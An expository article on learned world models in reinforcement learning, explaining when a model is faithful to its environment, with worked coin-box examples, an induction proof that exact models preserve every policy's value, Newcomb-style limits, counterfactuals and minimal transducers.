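# When a learned world model is indistinguishable from the real environment

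## Agents, environments and world models

A world model is a system that takes an agent's actions and generates outcomes in place of the agent's real environment. Today it is nearly always a neural network trained on recordings of that environment. With a world model, a robot can practise grasping a cup before it touches a real one, and a software agent can try a risky command without endangering a real computer. Researchers build world models because real experience is scarce or slow to collect, and because some of it is too dangerous to collect on purpose, such as how a self-driving car responds when pedestrians are in front of it.

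Practicing in a model helps an agent only to the extent that the model behaves like the environment. Defining "behaves like" requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn from reward.

### The loop of action and outcome

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever receives those actions and returns something. For a chess program, the environment includes the opponent. For a program that books flights, it includes the airline's website and the customer.

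At each time step, the agent picks an action, a, and the environment returns an outcome, y. The outcome includes an observation and, in many problems, a reward, which is a number that is larger for better results and negative for losses. *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality* (Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the possible actions and outcomes are finite in number. This still allows observations as detailed as digital photographs, because the number of possible photographs of a given size is enormous but finite.

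The history, h, is the full sequence of past actions and outcomes. It starts empty and grows by one action and one outcome at every step. Most environments respond with some randomness, so predictions can only assign a probability to each outcome. Pr(y | h, a) is the probability of outcome y when the agent takes action a after history h. For any fixed history and action, the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one.

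*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, defines an environment as this rule, a function from histories and actions to probabilities of outcomes. The definition leaves out the environment's internal workings and allows the probabilities to depend on the whole history. A short summary of the history may be enough in a particular problem, but Leike notes that no simpler summary is sufficient in general.

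The agent has a rule of its own, its policy, which gives the probability of each action after each history. A policy may be deterministic, in which case one action has probability one. Policy and environment together settle how likely any course of events is. Take a run of two steps. Its probability is a product of four factors:

(policy's probability of a₁) × Pr(y₁ | a₁) × (policy's probability of a₂ after a₁, y₁) × Pr(y₂ | a₁, y₁, a₂)

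Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write out the same product for runs of any length and then separate the policy's factors from the environment's. Neither group depends on the other's inner workings. This independence makes a world model possible, because an engineer can replace the environment's factors with a model's without changing the agent.

### Reward, return and value

An agent that cared only about its next reward would never pay a fare to get anywhere. Reinforcement learning therefore adds up rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards still to come, the return is

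r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, while a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10 when γ is 0.9. Kim and Lee multiply the sum by 1 − γ, which keeps the return between 0 and 1 if all the rewards are in that range, and doesn't change any decisions.

The discount factor also determines how far ahead an agent has reason to look. At 0.9, rewards after the first 44 steps carry less than one per cent of the total weight. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses 0.997 for Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. At that value, it takes 1,533 steps for the remaining weight to fall below one per cent.

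The return is random because outcomes are random. The value of a policy after a given history is its expected return from that point on, which is the probability-weighted average over all possible futures. The action-value is the expected return if the agent takes a given action now and follows the policy afterwards. It equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the policy after the next step.

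Suppose an agent can open a door or walk away. Opening the door gives a reward of −2 now and 10 at the next step, while walking away gives a reward of 1 now. Neither action leads to any further reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, opening the door has a value of −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 and walking away has a value of 1, so opening the door is better even though its immediate reward is lower.

An optimal policy is one with the highest possible value. An agent that knew the optimal action-values (the value of each action, assuming every later choice is the best available) could pick the action with the largest value at each step and would not need to plan. These values depend on the environment's probabilities. If the door in the example sticks half the time, opening it is worth 2.5. A model with the wrong probability of sticking gets this value wrong, and a large enough error reverses the ranking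 of the two actions. Lumbreras and colleagues give the example of a car that has to rank braking against accelerating correctly when a pedestrian steps out, even if the situation is rare.

### What counts as a world model

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their heads and try out actions on them. In Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, an agent learned a model from real experience and planned with it in the same loop. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber in which a controller was paired with a second module trained to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber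 showed that an agent could do all its training inside a simulation that a neural network had learned.

Researchers still disagree about what "world model" means. The Shanghai team holds that a physical world model should primarily understand its subject, meaning that it should identify hidden states and causes, with prediction secondary. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a model to predict how the robot's actions change the future, in a way that helps the robot decide what to do. A system that generates good-looking video of a kitchen but doesn't account for what the gripper does would not meet this requirement.

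An agent has no direct access to the inner workings of its environment. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, use the term "interface" for what the agent does have, which is its possible actions, its possible outcomes, and the probabilities that link sequences of actions to sequences of outcomes. Their title alludes to the philosophers' brain in a vat, which receives all its sensations from a computer and may have no way to find out. A model that reproduced the interface would put an AI agent in the same position, however clever the agent was. Describing an environment by its interface is the most useful approach for deciding whether a model can replace it, because the description doesn't depend on how the model works inside.

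Latent-state models are one of three kinds of learned world model in wide use. They compress each observation into a short list of numbers and predict the next list instead of the next image. Hafner and colleagues trained the policy of one such model, Dreamer 4, on recorded Minecraft play and then inside the model, without access to the game. They report that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds under that restriction. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

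Action-conditioned video models generate what a camera would show next, given the agent's actions. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) describes a model that produces video frame by frame and responds to camera movements and robot commands. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, released as a research preview in October 2026, keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*.

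The third kind is a language model that simulates a text-based environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, presents models trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other software. When an agent tries to run a Python script that needs too much memory, the model writes the error message that the real computer would have printed, without running the script.

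### Planning, training and evaluation

An agent that plans with a world model tests candidate actions in the model and compares their predicted returns before acting. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports such an experiment, in which a Gemini model broke a robot's task into steps and Genie 4 simulated them.

Training relies more heavily on the model, because the policy learns from experience that the model generates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the method of the Dreamer family, which Dreamer 4 adapts. The world model learns from real data and then generates imagined trajectories, and the policy shifts towards actions that lead to high imagined returns. The trajectories are finite, so a second network estimates the value of what would come after them. The policy can go through many updates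 between rounds of real data collection.

Evaluation uses the world model to test how well a policy performs, without changing the policy. Rosas and colleagues, for example, consider an operator who puts an AI agent into a simulated world before deployment and watches how it handles unusual situations.

The three uses place different demands on a model. A planner uses it to predict the results of actions available now. A policy in training keeps changing and may reach histories that nobody recorded. An evaluator may not know in advance what the agent will do, which is often the reason for testing it.

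Designers sometimes make a world model differ from the real environment on purpose. Because the differences are deliberate, the designer knows where they are. The Qwen Team can instruct their model to return incomplete search results, for example, so that the agent must learn to search for the rest. They report that agents trained with such disturbances outperformed agents trained only in real environments. An agent can also work without a world model. Kim and Lee observe that most reinforcement learning in practice is model-free, meaning that the agent learns values or a policy directly from experience, without simulating anything.

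### A box with a hidden coin

A very small environment can show where modelling gets difficult. A closed box holds a fair coin, which has been tossed before the agent arrives. The agent has two actions. "Look" reports the coin's face as "heads" or "tails" and leaves the coin unchanged. Each report is correct with probability 0.9, and errors are independent across reports. "Flip" tosses the coin again and returns "done". The box gives no reward, so each outcome consists only of an observation.

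Suppose two agents have each looked at the coin six times since the last flip. The first received "heads" every time, and the second received "tails" five times, then "heads". If both look again, the first should expect "heads" but the second should expect "tails", since the coin has not moved and the single "heads" was probably a false report. The probabilities for the next outcome therefore depend on the earlier history, even when the latest outcome and the action are the same.

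Rosas and colleagues distinguish two simpler kinds of interface. In a memoryless interface, the outcome depends only on the current action, as when the agent can only roll a die. In a fully observable one, it depends only on the previous outcome and the current action, as in noughts and crosses against an opponent who considers only the current board. The coin box belongs to the large class of partially observable Markov decision processes and is neither memoryless nor fully observable. In this class, the environment has a state (here the face of the coin) that changes in response to actions and that the agent observes only in part.

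A model of the box therefore needs memory that it carries from one step to the next and updates. After a flip, it must discard all the earlier reports, which no longer help predict the coin. A model that kept counting them would be as wrong as one that had never counted. The output "Done" doesn't reveal how the coin landed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives a similar example from ordinary software, where deleting a file can change the state of a computer without any informative output. The effect may appear only much later, when a program tries to open the file.

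Current types of world model handle memory in different ways. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how the Dreamer models keep a running internal state and combine it with each new observation, whereas some earlier designs inferred the situation from the present observation alone. A language model usually has the history in its prompt, which works until the relevant state is something like a large file system. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that such a state may be too big for a single prompt, so the detail that determines the next outcome can be missing. In video models, memory problems are visible on screen. The Free Press Journal, relaying other coverage of Genie 4, mentions details that drift as a simulation continues.

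How much a gap in a model's memory matters depends on what the agent does. Suppose a model of the coin box remembers only the most recent outcome but is otherwise as good as it can be. An agent that never looks more than twice between flips would find nothing wrong with it, because up to the second look only the latest outcome matters. An agent that looks a third time gets wrong probabilities. The model therefore fails the strictest requirement, which is that Pr(y | h, a) be the same in the model as in the environment for every possible history h and every action a. Few models of anything larger than a coin in a box will meet that requirement, so we also need to know when a model that fails it can still stand in for its environment.

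## The definition of a faithful world model

A world model is faithful to an environment when

Pr_M(y | h, a) = Pr_true(y | h, a)

for every reachable history h, every action a and every outcome y. The left-hand side is the probability that the model, M, generates y when it has already produced the history h and now receives action a. The right-hand side is the true environment's probability of the same outcome. Lumbreras and colleagues call a model that meets this condition operationally indistinguishable from the environment. The condition doesn't mention the inside of either machine, so their internal states may have nothing in common.

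### What the equation requires

The equation compares probabilities, so comparing one simulated outcome with one real outcome cannot establish that a model is faithful. Two real coin boxes of the same make will often give different results, and a faithful model's results will differ from a real box's exactly as often as a second real box's would.

The simplest model of the coin box has no memory. It responds to every "look" with "heads" or "tails", each with probability 0.5, and to every "flip" with "done". It is right on the first look, because the true probability of "heads" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Suppose the report is "heads". The coin now shows heads with probability 0.9, so the true probability of a second "heads" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while the model still gives 0.5. If the second report is "tails" instead, the coin is again equally likely to show heads or tails,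 and the model is right on the third look. The model also has the correct long-run frequency, since half of all reports in the real box are "heads". But it gets the correlation between reports wrong, because two looks in a row agree 82 per cent of the time in the real box and only 50 per cent of the time in the model.

"Every outcome" includes the unlikely ones. After six reports of "heads", a model that always generated the most probable outcome would report "heads" again, whereas the real box reports "tails" about once in ten looks. An agent trained in that model would learn that the reports contain no errors. Where outcomes include a reward, the model must also match the joint probability of each observation and reward, not just their separate probabilities.

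"Every action" includes actions that a particular agent would never take. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of the environment from a model of one agent and its environment running together. Their example is similar to the coin box. One action resets a hidden bit at random, the other holds it fixed, and each returns a noisy reading. They connect this environment to a controller that resets the bit, holds it once or twice, and then resets it again. Long runs of holding never occur, so a model of this controller and its environment can leave them out and still predict everything the controller will receive. The same model can't predict what a controller that holds the bit for longer will receive. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a compact model learned from one agent's runs may have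 this limitation.

Pr(y | h, a) is the probability of y when the agent takes action a, which can differ from the frequency of y in records where somebody took that action. For example, a technician who can see the coin through a window might choose "look" only when it shows heads, and flip again otherwise. In the technician's records, 90 per cent of the looks straight after a flip return "heads", but an agent without the window would get "heads" half the time. A model fitted to these records reproduces them perfectly but gives the wrong probability for the agent. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes the general point that a predictor of outcomes from recorded actions is not automatically a model of what happens when an agent intervenes.

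*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) works out when the two probabilities are equal. The main requirement is that the recorded history contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result. The probabilities differ in the coin box because the technician acted on the hidden state without recording it. A hidden state alone would not make them differ. The records must also contain each action of interest, since they can't show the effects of an action that nobody took.

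The definition applies to "every reachable history", and Lumbreras and colleagues define these histories as a tree. The empty history is reachable, and so is any reachable history extended by an action and an outcome that has positive probability after that action. In the coin box, no reachable history contains "heads" as the response to "flip". The restriction is needed because conditional probabilities are undefined after an impossible history. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) defines the probability of the next outcome as the probability of all outcomes up to and including it, divided by the probability of the outcomes before it, and this denominator is zero after an impossible history.

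The restriction to reachable histories makes no difference in practice, because a faithful model gives impossible outcomes a probability of zero and so never generates an unreachable history by itself. The model must still be correct on improbable histories. For example, an agent that looks at the coin 100 times without flipping it sees "heads" every time in about one run in 75,000, and a faithful model must give the right probabilities after that history too.

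### Keeping the memory in step

An agent in the middle of a task needs to simulate what may follow from its present history, so something must first put the model's memory into a suitable state. Lumbreras and colleagues call this component an encoder, a function E that maps a history h to a memory state E(h). The model then runs on its own, drawing an outcome and updating its memory at each step.

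They distinguish two conditions on the pair of model and encoder. *Predictive consistency* requires the right probabilities for the next outcome:

Pr_M(y | E(h), a) = Pr_true(y | h, a)

*Exactness* adds a requirement on the memory. Let U be the model's own update rule, and let hay be the history h extended by action a and outcome y. Whenever y has positive probability in the true environment,

U(E(h), a, y) = E(hay)

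The model can compute the memory state for the longer history by updating E(h), or the encoder can compute it by processing the longer history from scratch. In an exact model, both methods give the same state.

A broken model of the coin box shows why the second condition is needed. Its memory holds one number, the probability that the coin shows heads. Its encoder computes that number correctly from any history, but its update rule leaves the number unchanged after a look. The next-outcome probabilities are right after every real history, so the model is predictively consistent. After one "heads", for example, the memory holds 0.9 and the model correctly gives another "heads" a probability of 0.82. But once the model has generated a second "heads" itself, its memory still holds 0.9, so it gives a third "heads" 0.82 again instead of the correct 0.89. After the first "heads", it therefore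 gives two more in a row a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.73. Testing the model one step at a time, with its memory reset from the real history before every prediction, would not reveal the error.

For models with a finite classical memory, Lumbreras and colleagues fix the encoder, which starts from the model's initial memory and applies the model's update for each action and outcome in the history. The encoder's memory therefore always matches the memory the model reaches through its updates, so a model that gives the right probabilities after every reachable history is automatically exact. Exactness is an extra requirement only when the encoder is a separate component, as when one neural network reads the history and another runs the simulation.

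### Why an exact model preserves every policy's results

Lumbreras and colleagues prove that, for any reachable history h and any policy acting from h onwards, every possible continuation has the same probability in the true environment as in an exact model whose memory is set to E(h).

The proof is by induction on the number of steps, k. The same induction also proves that whenever a continuation has positive probability, the history it leads to is reachable and the model's memory equals E of that history.

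For k = 0, the only continuation is the empty one, which has probability one in both the model and the environment, and the encoder has set the memory to E(h).

Suppose both claims hold after k steps. Let g be the full history at that point, p the probability of having got there from h, and m the model's memory. If p is zero, every longer continuation through g also has probability zero in both. Otherwise, write π(a | g) for the policy's probability of action a after g. The probability of getting to g and then seeing action a and outcome y is

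p × π(a | g) × Pr_true(y | g, a) in the environment,

p × π(a | g) × Pr_M(y | m, a) in the model.

The factor p is the same by assumption, and π(a | g) is the same because the policy receives the same history in the model and the true environment. By the second claim, g is reachable and m equals E(g), so predictive consistency makes the last factors equal, and the products are therefore equal. If the products are positive, y has positive probability in the true environment, so the extended history g a y is reachable. The update condition then gives the memory the value E(g a y). Both claims therefore hold after k + 1 steps, which completes the induction.

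Every policy has the same value in the model and the environment, because the probabilities that weight the returns are the same in both. This holds even though the return is an infinite sum. If no reward is larger than R in size, the rewards after the first n steps contribute at most Rγⁿ/(1 − γ), which shrinks to zero as n grows. The same argument works when the first action is fixed, so action-values agree too. The highest value over all policies is also the same. The model and the environment therefore have the same optimal actions after every reachable history, including any ties.

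The proof holds for any policy, from a crude rule to a highly intelligent program, including one built specifically to detect simulations. The policy can use only the history, and every history is as likely in the model as in the environment. The proof makes Rosas and colleagues' brain-in-a-vat comparison precise.

### One wrong probability is enough

The converse also holds. Suppose a model has a wrong probability somewhere on the tree of reachable histories, and let h be a shortest history at which the probability of some outcome y after some action a is wrong. All the model's probabilities on the way to h are then correct. A policy that takes the actions in h regardless of what it observes, and then takes a, reaches h with the same positive probability in the model and in the environment. The probability of y then differs, so the policy's distribution over trajectories differs between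 the model and the environment. For the memoryless model of the coin box, "look twice" is such a policy. It gets "heads" both times with probability 0.41 in the real box and 0.25 in the model.

The policy in this argument follows a fixed list of actions, whatever it observes. Such lists are enough to expose any error, which is why some definitions compare whole sequences of outcomes for each sequence of actions and don't mention policies. A single policy that chooses at random among all the actions at every step could even expose every error, because it has some chance of producing any list, but it might need a huge number of runs. If an error in the coin box appeared only after 100 consecutive looks, an agent choosing between "look" and "flip" by tossing a fair coin would begin with those 100 looks about once in 10³⁰ runs.

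A model can have wrong probabilities and still give correct values. The coin box gives no reward, so every policy has a value of zero both in the box and in the memoryless model. This changes if we add a third action, "bet", which looks at the coin and gives a reward of 1 for a report of "heads" and −2 for "tails". After a single "heads", betting once has an expected reward of 0.82 − 0.36 = 0.46 in the real box but 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in the memoryless model, so an agent that relied on the model would turn down a good bet. A faithful model guarantees good decisions whatever the rewards are, but an unfaithful one may be enough for a particular set of rewards.

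### From sequential machines to interfaces

The practice of judging a machine only by its inputs and outputs goes back at least to 1956, when Edward Moore published his thought experiments on sequential machines. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states, and its state changes with each input. The experimenter chooses the inputs and reads the outputs but can't look inside the machine. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text hosted by the University of Auckland's computer science department, defines two states as distinguishable if some string of inputs leads to different outputs depending on which of the two states the machine starts in.

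Moore also proved that in some machines, every pair of states is distinguishable and yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in, because an experiment changes the machine. An input that would help separate one pair of states may send another pair into the same state, and after that their outputs are always identical. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Similarly, after a "flip" in the coin box, no later action can recover how the coin lay before. For the converse result above, this means that a policy exposes a wrong probability to someone who can run it many times from the same starting point, but a single run of a single box may not reveal the error.

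Moore compared the states of a machine. Marcus Hutter, who developed a general theory of reinforcement learning around 2000, refers only to observations in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), and lets the environment depend on the complete history. Veness, Hutter and colleagues use the same idea in a practical approximation to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones.

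Veness and colleagues define an environment as a function that assigns a probability to each sequence of outcomes, given a sequence of actions. Summing these probabilities over all possible last outcomes must give the probability of the shorter sequence, whatever the last action was, so an action cannot affect earlier outcomes. They apply this definition to both the true environment and the agent's model of it, so it makes sense to ask whether the two are equal.

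Rosas and colleagues' "interface" is closely based on this idea, and they call an interface "anticipation-free" when future actions don't affect earlier outcomes. In their account, a world model is one of many possible mechanisms that could produce a given interface. They advise a designer to consider all the models that an agent couldn't tell apart and then choose one for other reasons, such as how much computation it needs. For example, a simulation for testing a simple robot doesn't have to include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet.

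### What the definition assumes

Faithfulness is relative to an interface, and someone has to decide what the interface includes. Suppose an agent books flights through a simulated website whose pages all have the right probabilities but take twice as long to load. An agent that can measure time will notice the difference. The designer can fix this by including the delay in the outcome, which requires the model to reproduce delays too. The equation does not cover consequences left out of the outcomes, including effects that never return to the agent. For example, a simulated booking produces a confirmation number but does not put anyone on a plane.

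The notation Pr(y | h, a) also assumes that the outcome depends on what the agent has done and not on its policy. This still allows for opponents who learn, such as a poker player who has noticed an agent's bluffs, because they react to actions in the history. Hutter's framework explicitly includes adversarial environments. The assumption fails when the environment responds to what the agent *would* do.

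Newcomb's problem is the standard example. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would leave the open one. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's program and fills the closed box with a probability equal to the program's own probability of taking only that box. One program takes only the closed box with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, and both happen to do so. Their histories (empty) and actions are the same, but the first finds the million with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, so no single value of Pr(y | h, a) is correct for both. A model fitted to one program's experience would be wrong for the other, and a larger memory wouldn't help.

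Theorists handle such cases by making the policy an input. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), a paper on causal decision theory (CDT), does this with a "dependence function", which maps the agent's policy to the policies of other parts of the environment. If the function returns the agent's policy unchanged for one of these parts, that part is in effect a copy of the agent. A world model for this setting would need to take the whole policy as input, not just one action at a time.

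Ordinary learning methods also have trouble here. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about agents that learn action-values in Newcomb-like environments. These agents can only settle on "ratifiable" policies, meaning policies that still look best once the environment has responded to them. Always taking only the closed box isn't ratifiable, because the million is then reliably there and taking the open box as well appears to add $1,000. Yet an agent that always leaves the open box ends up far richer than one that always takes both. Few environments contain a predictor this good, but a program whose code others can read or copy is more likely to face one than a person is.

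### What would have happened otherwise

A faithful model gives the right probabilities for what will happen if an agent takes any action after any history. It may still be wrong about what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently.

Two versions of the coin box can work differently and still be faithful models of each other. Box A tosses its coin at every "flip". Box B tosses its coin only if the agent has looked since the last toss, and otherwise turns the coin over. Turning over a fair coin that nobody has looked at leaves it equally likely to show heads or tails, so the two boxes have the same outcome probabilities after every history.

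Suppose an agent's first action is "flip", its second is "look", and the report is "heads". Would the coin have shown heads at that moment if the agent hadn't flipped it? In box A the earlier face is independent of the new one, so the probability is 0.5. In box B the flip turned the coin over. The coin shows heads now with probability 0.9, so it would have shown heads without the flip with probability 0.1. No experiment through the interface can determine which answer is right, because no agent can both flip the coin and leave it alone at the same moment.

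Yang and colleagues raise the same issue for robots. If pushing a block into place works 60 per cent of the time and grasping it works 70 per cent, a faithful model gives both figures, and therefore the average benefit of switching from pushing to grasping, which is 10 percentage points. But these figures don't determine how common the cases are where the push would work but the grasp would fail. They could make up anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent of all attempts. Yang and colleagues prove that recorded data can't settle this in general, because each record contains the result of only one action.

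Their own system infers one physical situation from the history, including masses, friction and random noise, and simulates every candidate action in it. The additional answers depend on the causal structure the system assumes, which the recorded outcomes can't fully confirm. Pairing the simulations also has a more modest benefit, even if those answers are wrong. When the results of two actions have correlation ρ across shared situations, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.8, a planner needs a fifth as many simulations to compare two actions with the same precision.

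An agent that only maximises its expected return can ignore all this, because a faithful model already gives it the right values. But it matters to a planner that must avoid switching to an action that would often do worse in the same situation, and to an investigator who wants to know whether braking earlier would have prevented a particular crash.

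## Different machines with the same behaviour

Boxes A and B show that a faithful model can use a different mechanism from the environment's. Among the many mechanisms with identical behaviour, some need far less memory than others, and some have internal states that are much easier to understand. Rosas and colleagues compare such models and find that none is best for every purpose.

### Transducers and their matrices

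A transducer has a set of memory states and a starting distribution over them. At each step it receives an action, then draws an outcome and a new memory state together, with probabilities that depend only on the action and the current memory state. Every partially observable Markov decision process is a transducer, with the environment's hidden state as the memory state. *On the Theory of Stochastic Automata* (Cakir, Saleemi and Zimmermann, 2021) describes such machines with matrices.

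If the machine has n memory states, each pair of an action a and an outcome y has an n × n matrix, T(y | a). The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, when it is in state i and receives a, produces y and moves to state j. The coin box has two memory states, heads up and tails up. With a slash between the first row and the second, its matrices are

T(heads | look) = (0.9, 0 / 0, 0.1)

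T(tails | look) = (0.1, 0 / 0, 0.9)

T(done | flip) = (0.5, 0.5 / 0.5, 0.5)

The zeros in the "look" matrices mean that looking never turns the coin. Each row of a single matrix can sum to less than 1, because the same action may have other outcomes. Adding the two "look" matrices gives a matrix whose rows each sum to 1.

Let p be the starting distribution, written as a row, which is (0.5, 0.5) for the coin box. The probability of a whole sequence of outcomes is then a product of matrices:

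Pr(y₁, …, yₜ | a₁, …, aₜ) = p · T(y₁ | a₁) · T(y₂ | a₂) · … · T(yₜ | aₜ) · **1**

The final **1** is a column of ones, which adds up the entries of the row before it. Each multiplication sums over all the ways the hidden state could have changed, so there is no need to list them.

For two looks that both return "heads", the row goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.05) to (0.405, 0.005). The last row adds up to 0.41, the probability given earlier for two "heads". The proportions within a row show how likely each side is to be up. In (0.45, 0.05), heads up has nine times the weight of tails up, so after one "heads" the coin shows heads with probability 0.9. If the agent flips the coin at that point, the row becomes (0.25, 0.25) and the evidence from the first look is lost.

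### Storing everything, then merging

Rosas and colleagues prove that every environment in which later actions can't affect earlier outcomes has at least one transducer. This transducer's memory state is the whole history h, and it generates each outcome y by looking up Pr(y | h, a), where a is the current action. They compare it to Funes, the Borges character who can't forget anything. A language model that simulates a computer from the full transcript in its prompt works in much the same way.

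This model is faithful by construction but very wasteful. Each step in the coin box adds one of three possible pairs to the history ("look" with "heads", "look" with "tails", or "flip" with "done"), so after 20 steps there are about 3.5 billion possible memory states. Some environments, such as a resettable clock that Lumbreras and colleagues constructed, have no faithful transducer with finitely many states, but many have a small one.

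The standard way to shrink a transducer is bisimulation, which merges states that behave alike. Two states can merge if they give each outcome the same probability after each action and, for each action and outcome, have the same probability of moving into each group of merged states. These merges leave every outcome probability unchanged.

A comparison of two states has to use the joint probabilities of the outcome and the next group, because two states can match on each separately and still behave differently. Suppose "heads" and "tails" each have probability 0.5 in both state P and state P′. In P, "heads" always leads to state Q and "tails" to state R, while in P′, "heads" always leads to R and "tails" to Q. P and P′ have the same outcome probabilities and the same chance of moving to Q. But if Q always reports "heads" and R always reports "tails", a machine that starts in P gives the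 same outcome twice, and a machine that starts in P′ gives two different outcomes.

Rosas and colleagues describe a robot that handles a deck of cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only the colour of the top card. A full pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. All the orders with the same pattern of red and black behave alike, because neither action reveals the numbers or suits. Merging them leaves about 5 × 10¹⁴ states, and the robot could never distinguish this smaller model from the full deck.

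Cakir and colleagues merge states on a looser criterion. They merge two states if both give the same probability to every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions, regardless of how the memory changes along the way. A program can then keep one state from each group and discard the others.

### When no smaller transducer exists

Merging states can leave a machine larger than it needs to be. Suppose a model of the coin box has a third memory state, "undecided", besides heads up and tails up. The model starts in this state and returns to it after every flip, and it picks heads up or tails up only when the agent next looks. The chance of a "heads" report on the next look is 0.9 from heads up, 0.1 from tails up and 0.5 from undecided, so no two of the states can merge. But the undecided state is unnecessary, because the model could pick heads up or tails up at the flip instead.

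The redundancy shows up in the probabilities of longer sequences, starting from each state:

| Outcomes | Heads up | Tails up | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Heads" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "Heads", "heads" | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

In every row, the last number is the average of the other two, however long the sequence is. The rows therefore have only two independent directions, even though each contains three numbers. The number of independent directions among all such rows is the *canonical dimension* of the transducer.

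There are infinitely many sequences, but a program needs to check only those of up to n − 1 steps. Cakir and colleagues prove this by showing that if making the sequences one step longer adds no new direction, making them longer still won't add any either. The empty sequence supplies the first direction and there can be at most n, so the search must stop by step n − 1.

If the canonical dimension equals the number of states, no transducer with fewer states has the same behaviour. The two-state model of the coin box passes this test because the rows (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.1) point in different directions. Cakir and colleagues compare machines over all possible starting distributions. If a machine has a fixed start, the rows of weights it can reach, such as (0.5, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.05), must also span all n dimensions. Otherwise the test would count states that the machine never enters.

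### Negative probabilities

Sometimes no smaller transducer with the same behaviour exists, even when the canonical dimension is below the number of states. For example, a second box has a left drawer and a right drawer, each initially holding a freshly tossed coin. The action "left" opens the left drawer and reports its coin without error, but the jolt tosses the right coin again. The action "right" does the same with left and right swapped.

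The obvious model has four states, one for each arrangement of the two coins, where HT means heads on the left and tails on the right. An equal mixture of HH and TT behaves exactly like an equal mixture of HT and TH. In both mixtures, the first drawer the agent opens shows heads half the time, and opening it destroys the evidence about the other coin, so the agent never finds out whether the two coins matched. One of the four directions is therefore redundant, and the canonical dimension is three.

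Yet a transducer with three states cannot reproduce this box. After "left" reports heads, another "left" is certain to report heads, so the machine must be in a state that always answers "left" with heads. There must also be states that always answer "left" with tails, "right" with heads, and "right" with tails. With only three states, at least one of the two certain answers to "left" must come from a single state. Suppose s is the only state that always answers "left" with heads. The right coin is freshly tossed when the machine enters s, so s must answer "right" with heads half the time. One of the other two states must then always answer "right" with heads, and the other must always answer "right" with tails. By the same reasoning, each of those two states answers "left" with heads half the time, so no state always answers "left" with tails.

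A *generalised transducer* gets down to three states by dropping the requirement that weights and matrix entries be positive or zero. The formula for the probability of a sequence stays the same, and its results must still be ordinary probabilities. Since HH and TT together behave like HT and TH together, the model can replace HH with

HT + TH − TT

This combination gives heads on the left with probability 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and heads on the right with probability 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, as HH should. After "left" gives heads, the box is equally likely to be in HH or HT. The three-state model represents this with weights of 1 on HT, ½ on TH and −½ on TT. These weights add up to 1 and correctly give heads on the left with probability 1 and heads on the right with probability ½.

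A simulation cannot pick a state at random with probability −½, so it cannot follow a definite path through the states of a generalised transducer. Rosas and colleagues therefore describe these transducers as opaque. A program can still generate outcomes by keeping the whole list of weights and updating it with the matrices.

A generalised transducer can always be reduced to the minimum number of states. Rosas and colleagues describe a method that puts the rows of probabilities into one large matrix, uses singular value decomposition to find the matrix's independent directions, and rewrites the model using only those directions. For ordinary transducers, they know of no general algorithm that builds one whose number of states equals its canonical dimension, even when such a transducer exists.

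### Predictive states

The two-state model of the coin box has the fewest states possible for a transducer with this behaviour, but an observer outside the box can't tell which state it is in. No number of looks reveals the coin's face with certainty. To keep its own model synchronised with the box, an agent needs memory states that it can work out from the history.

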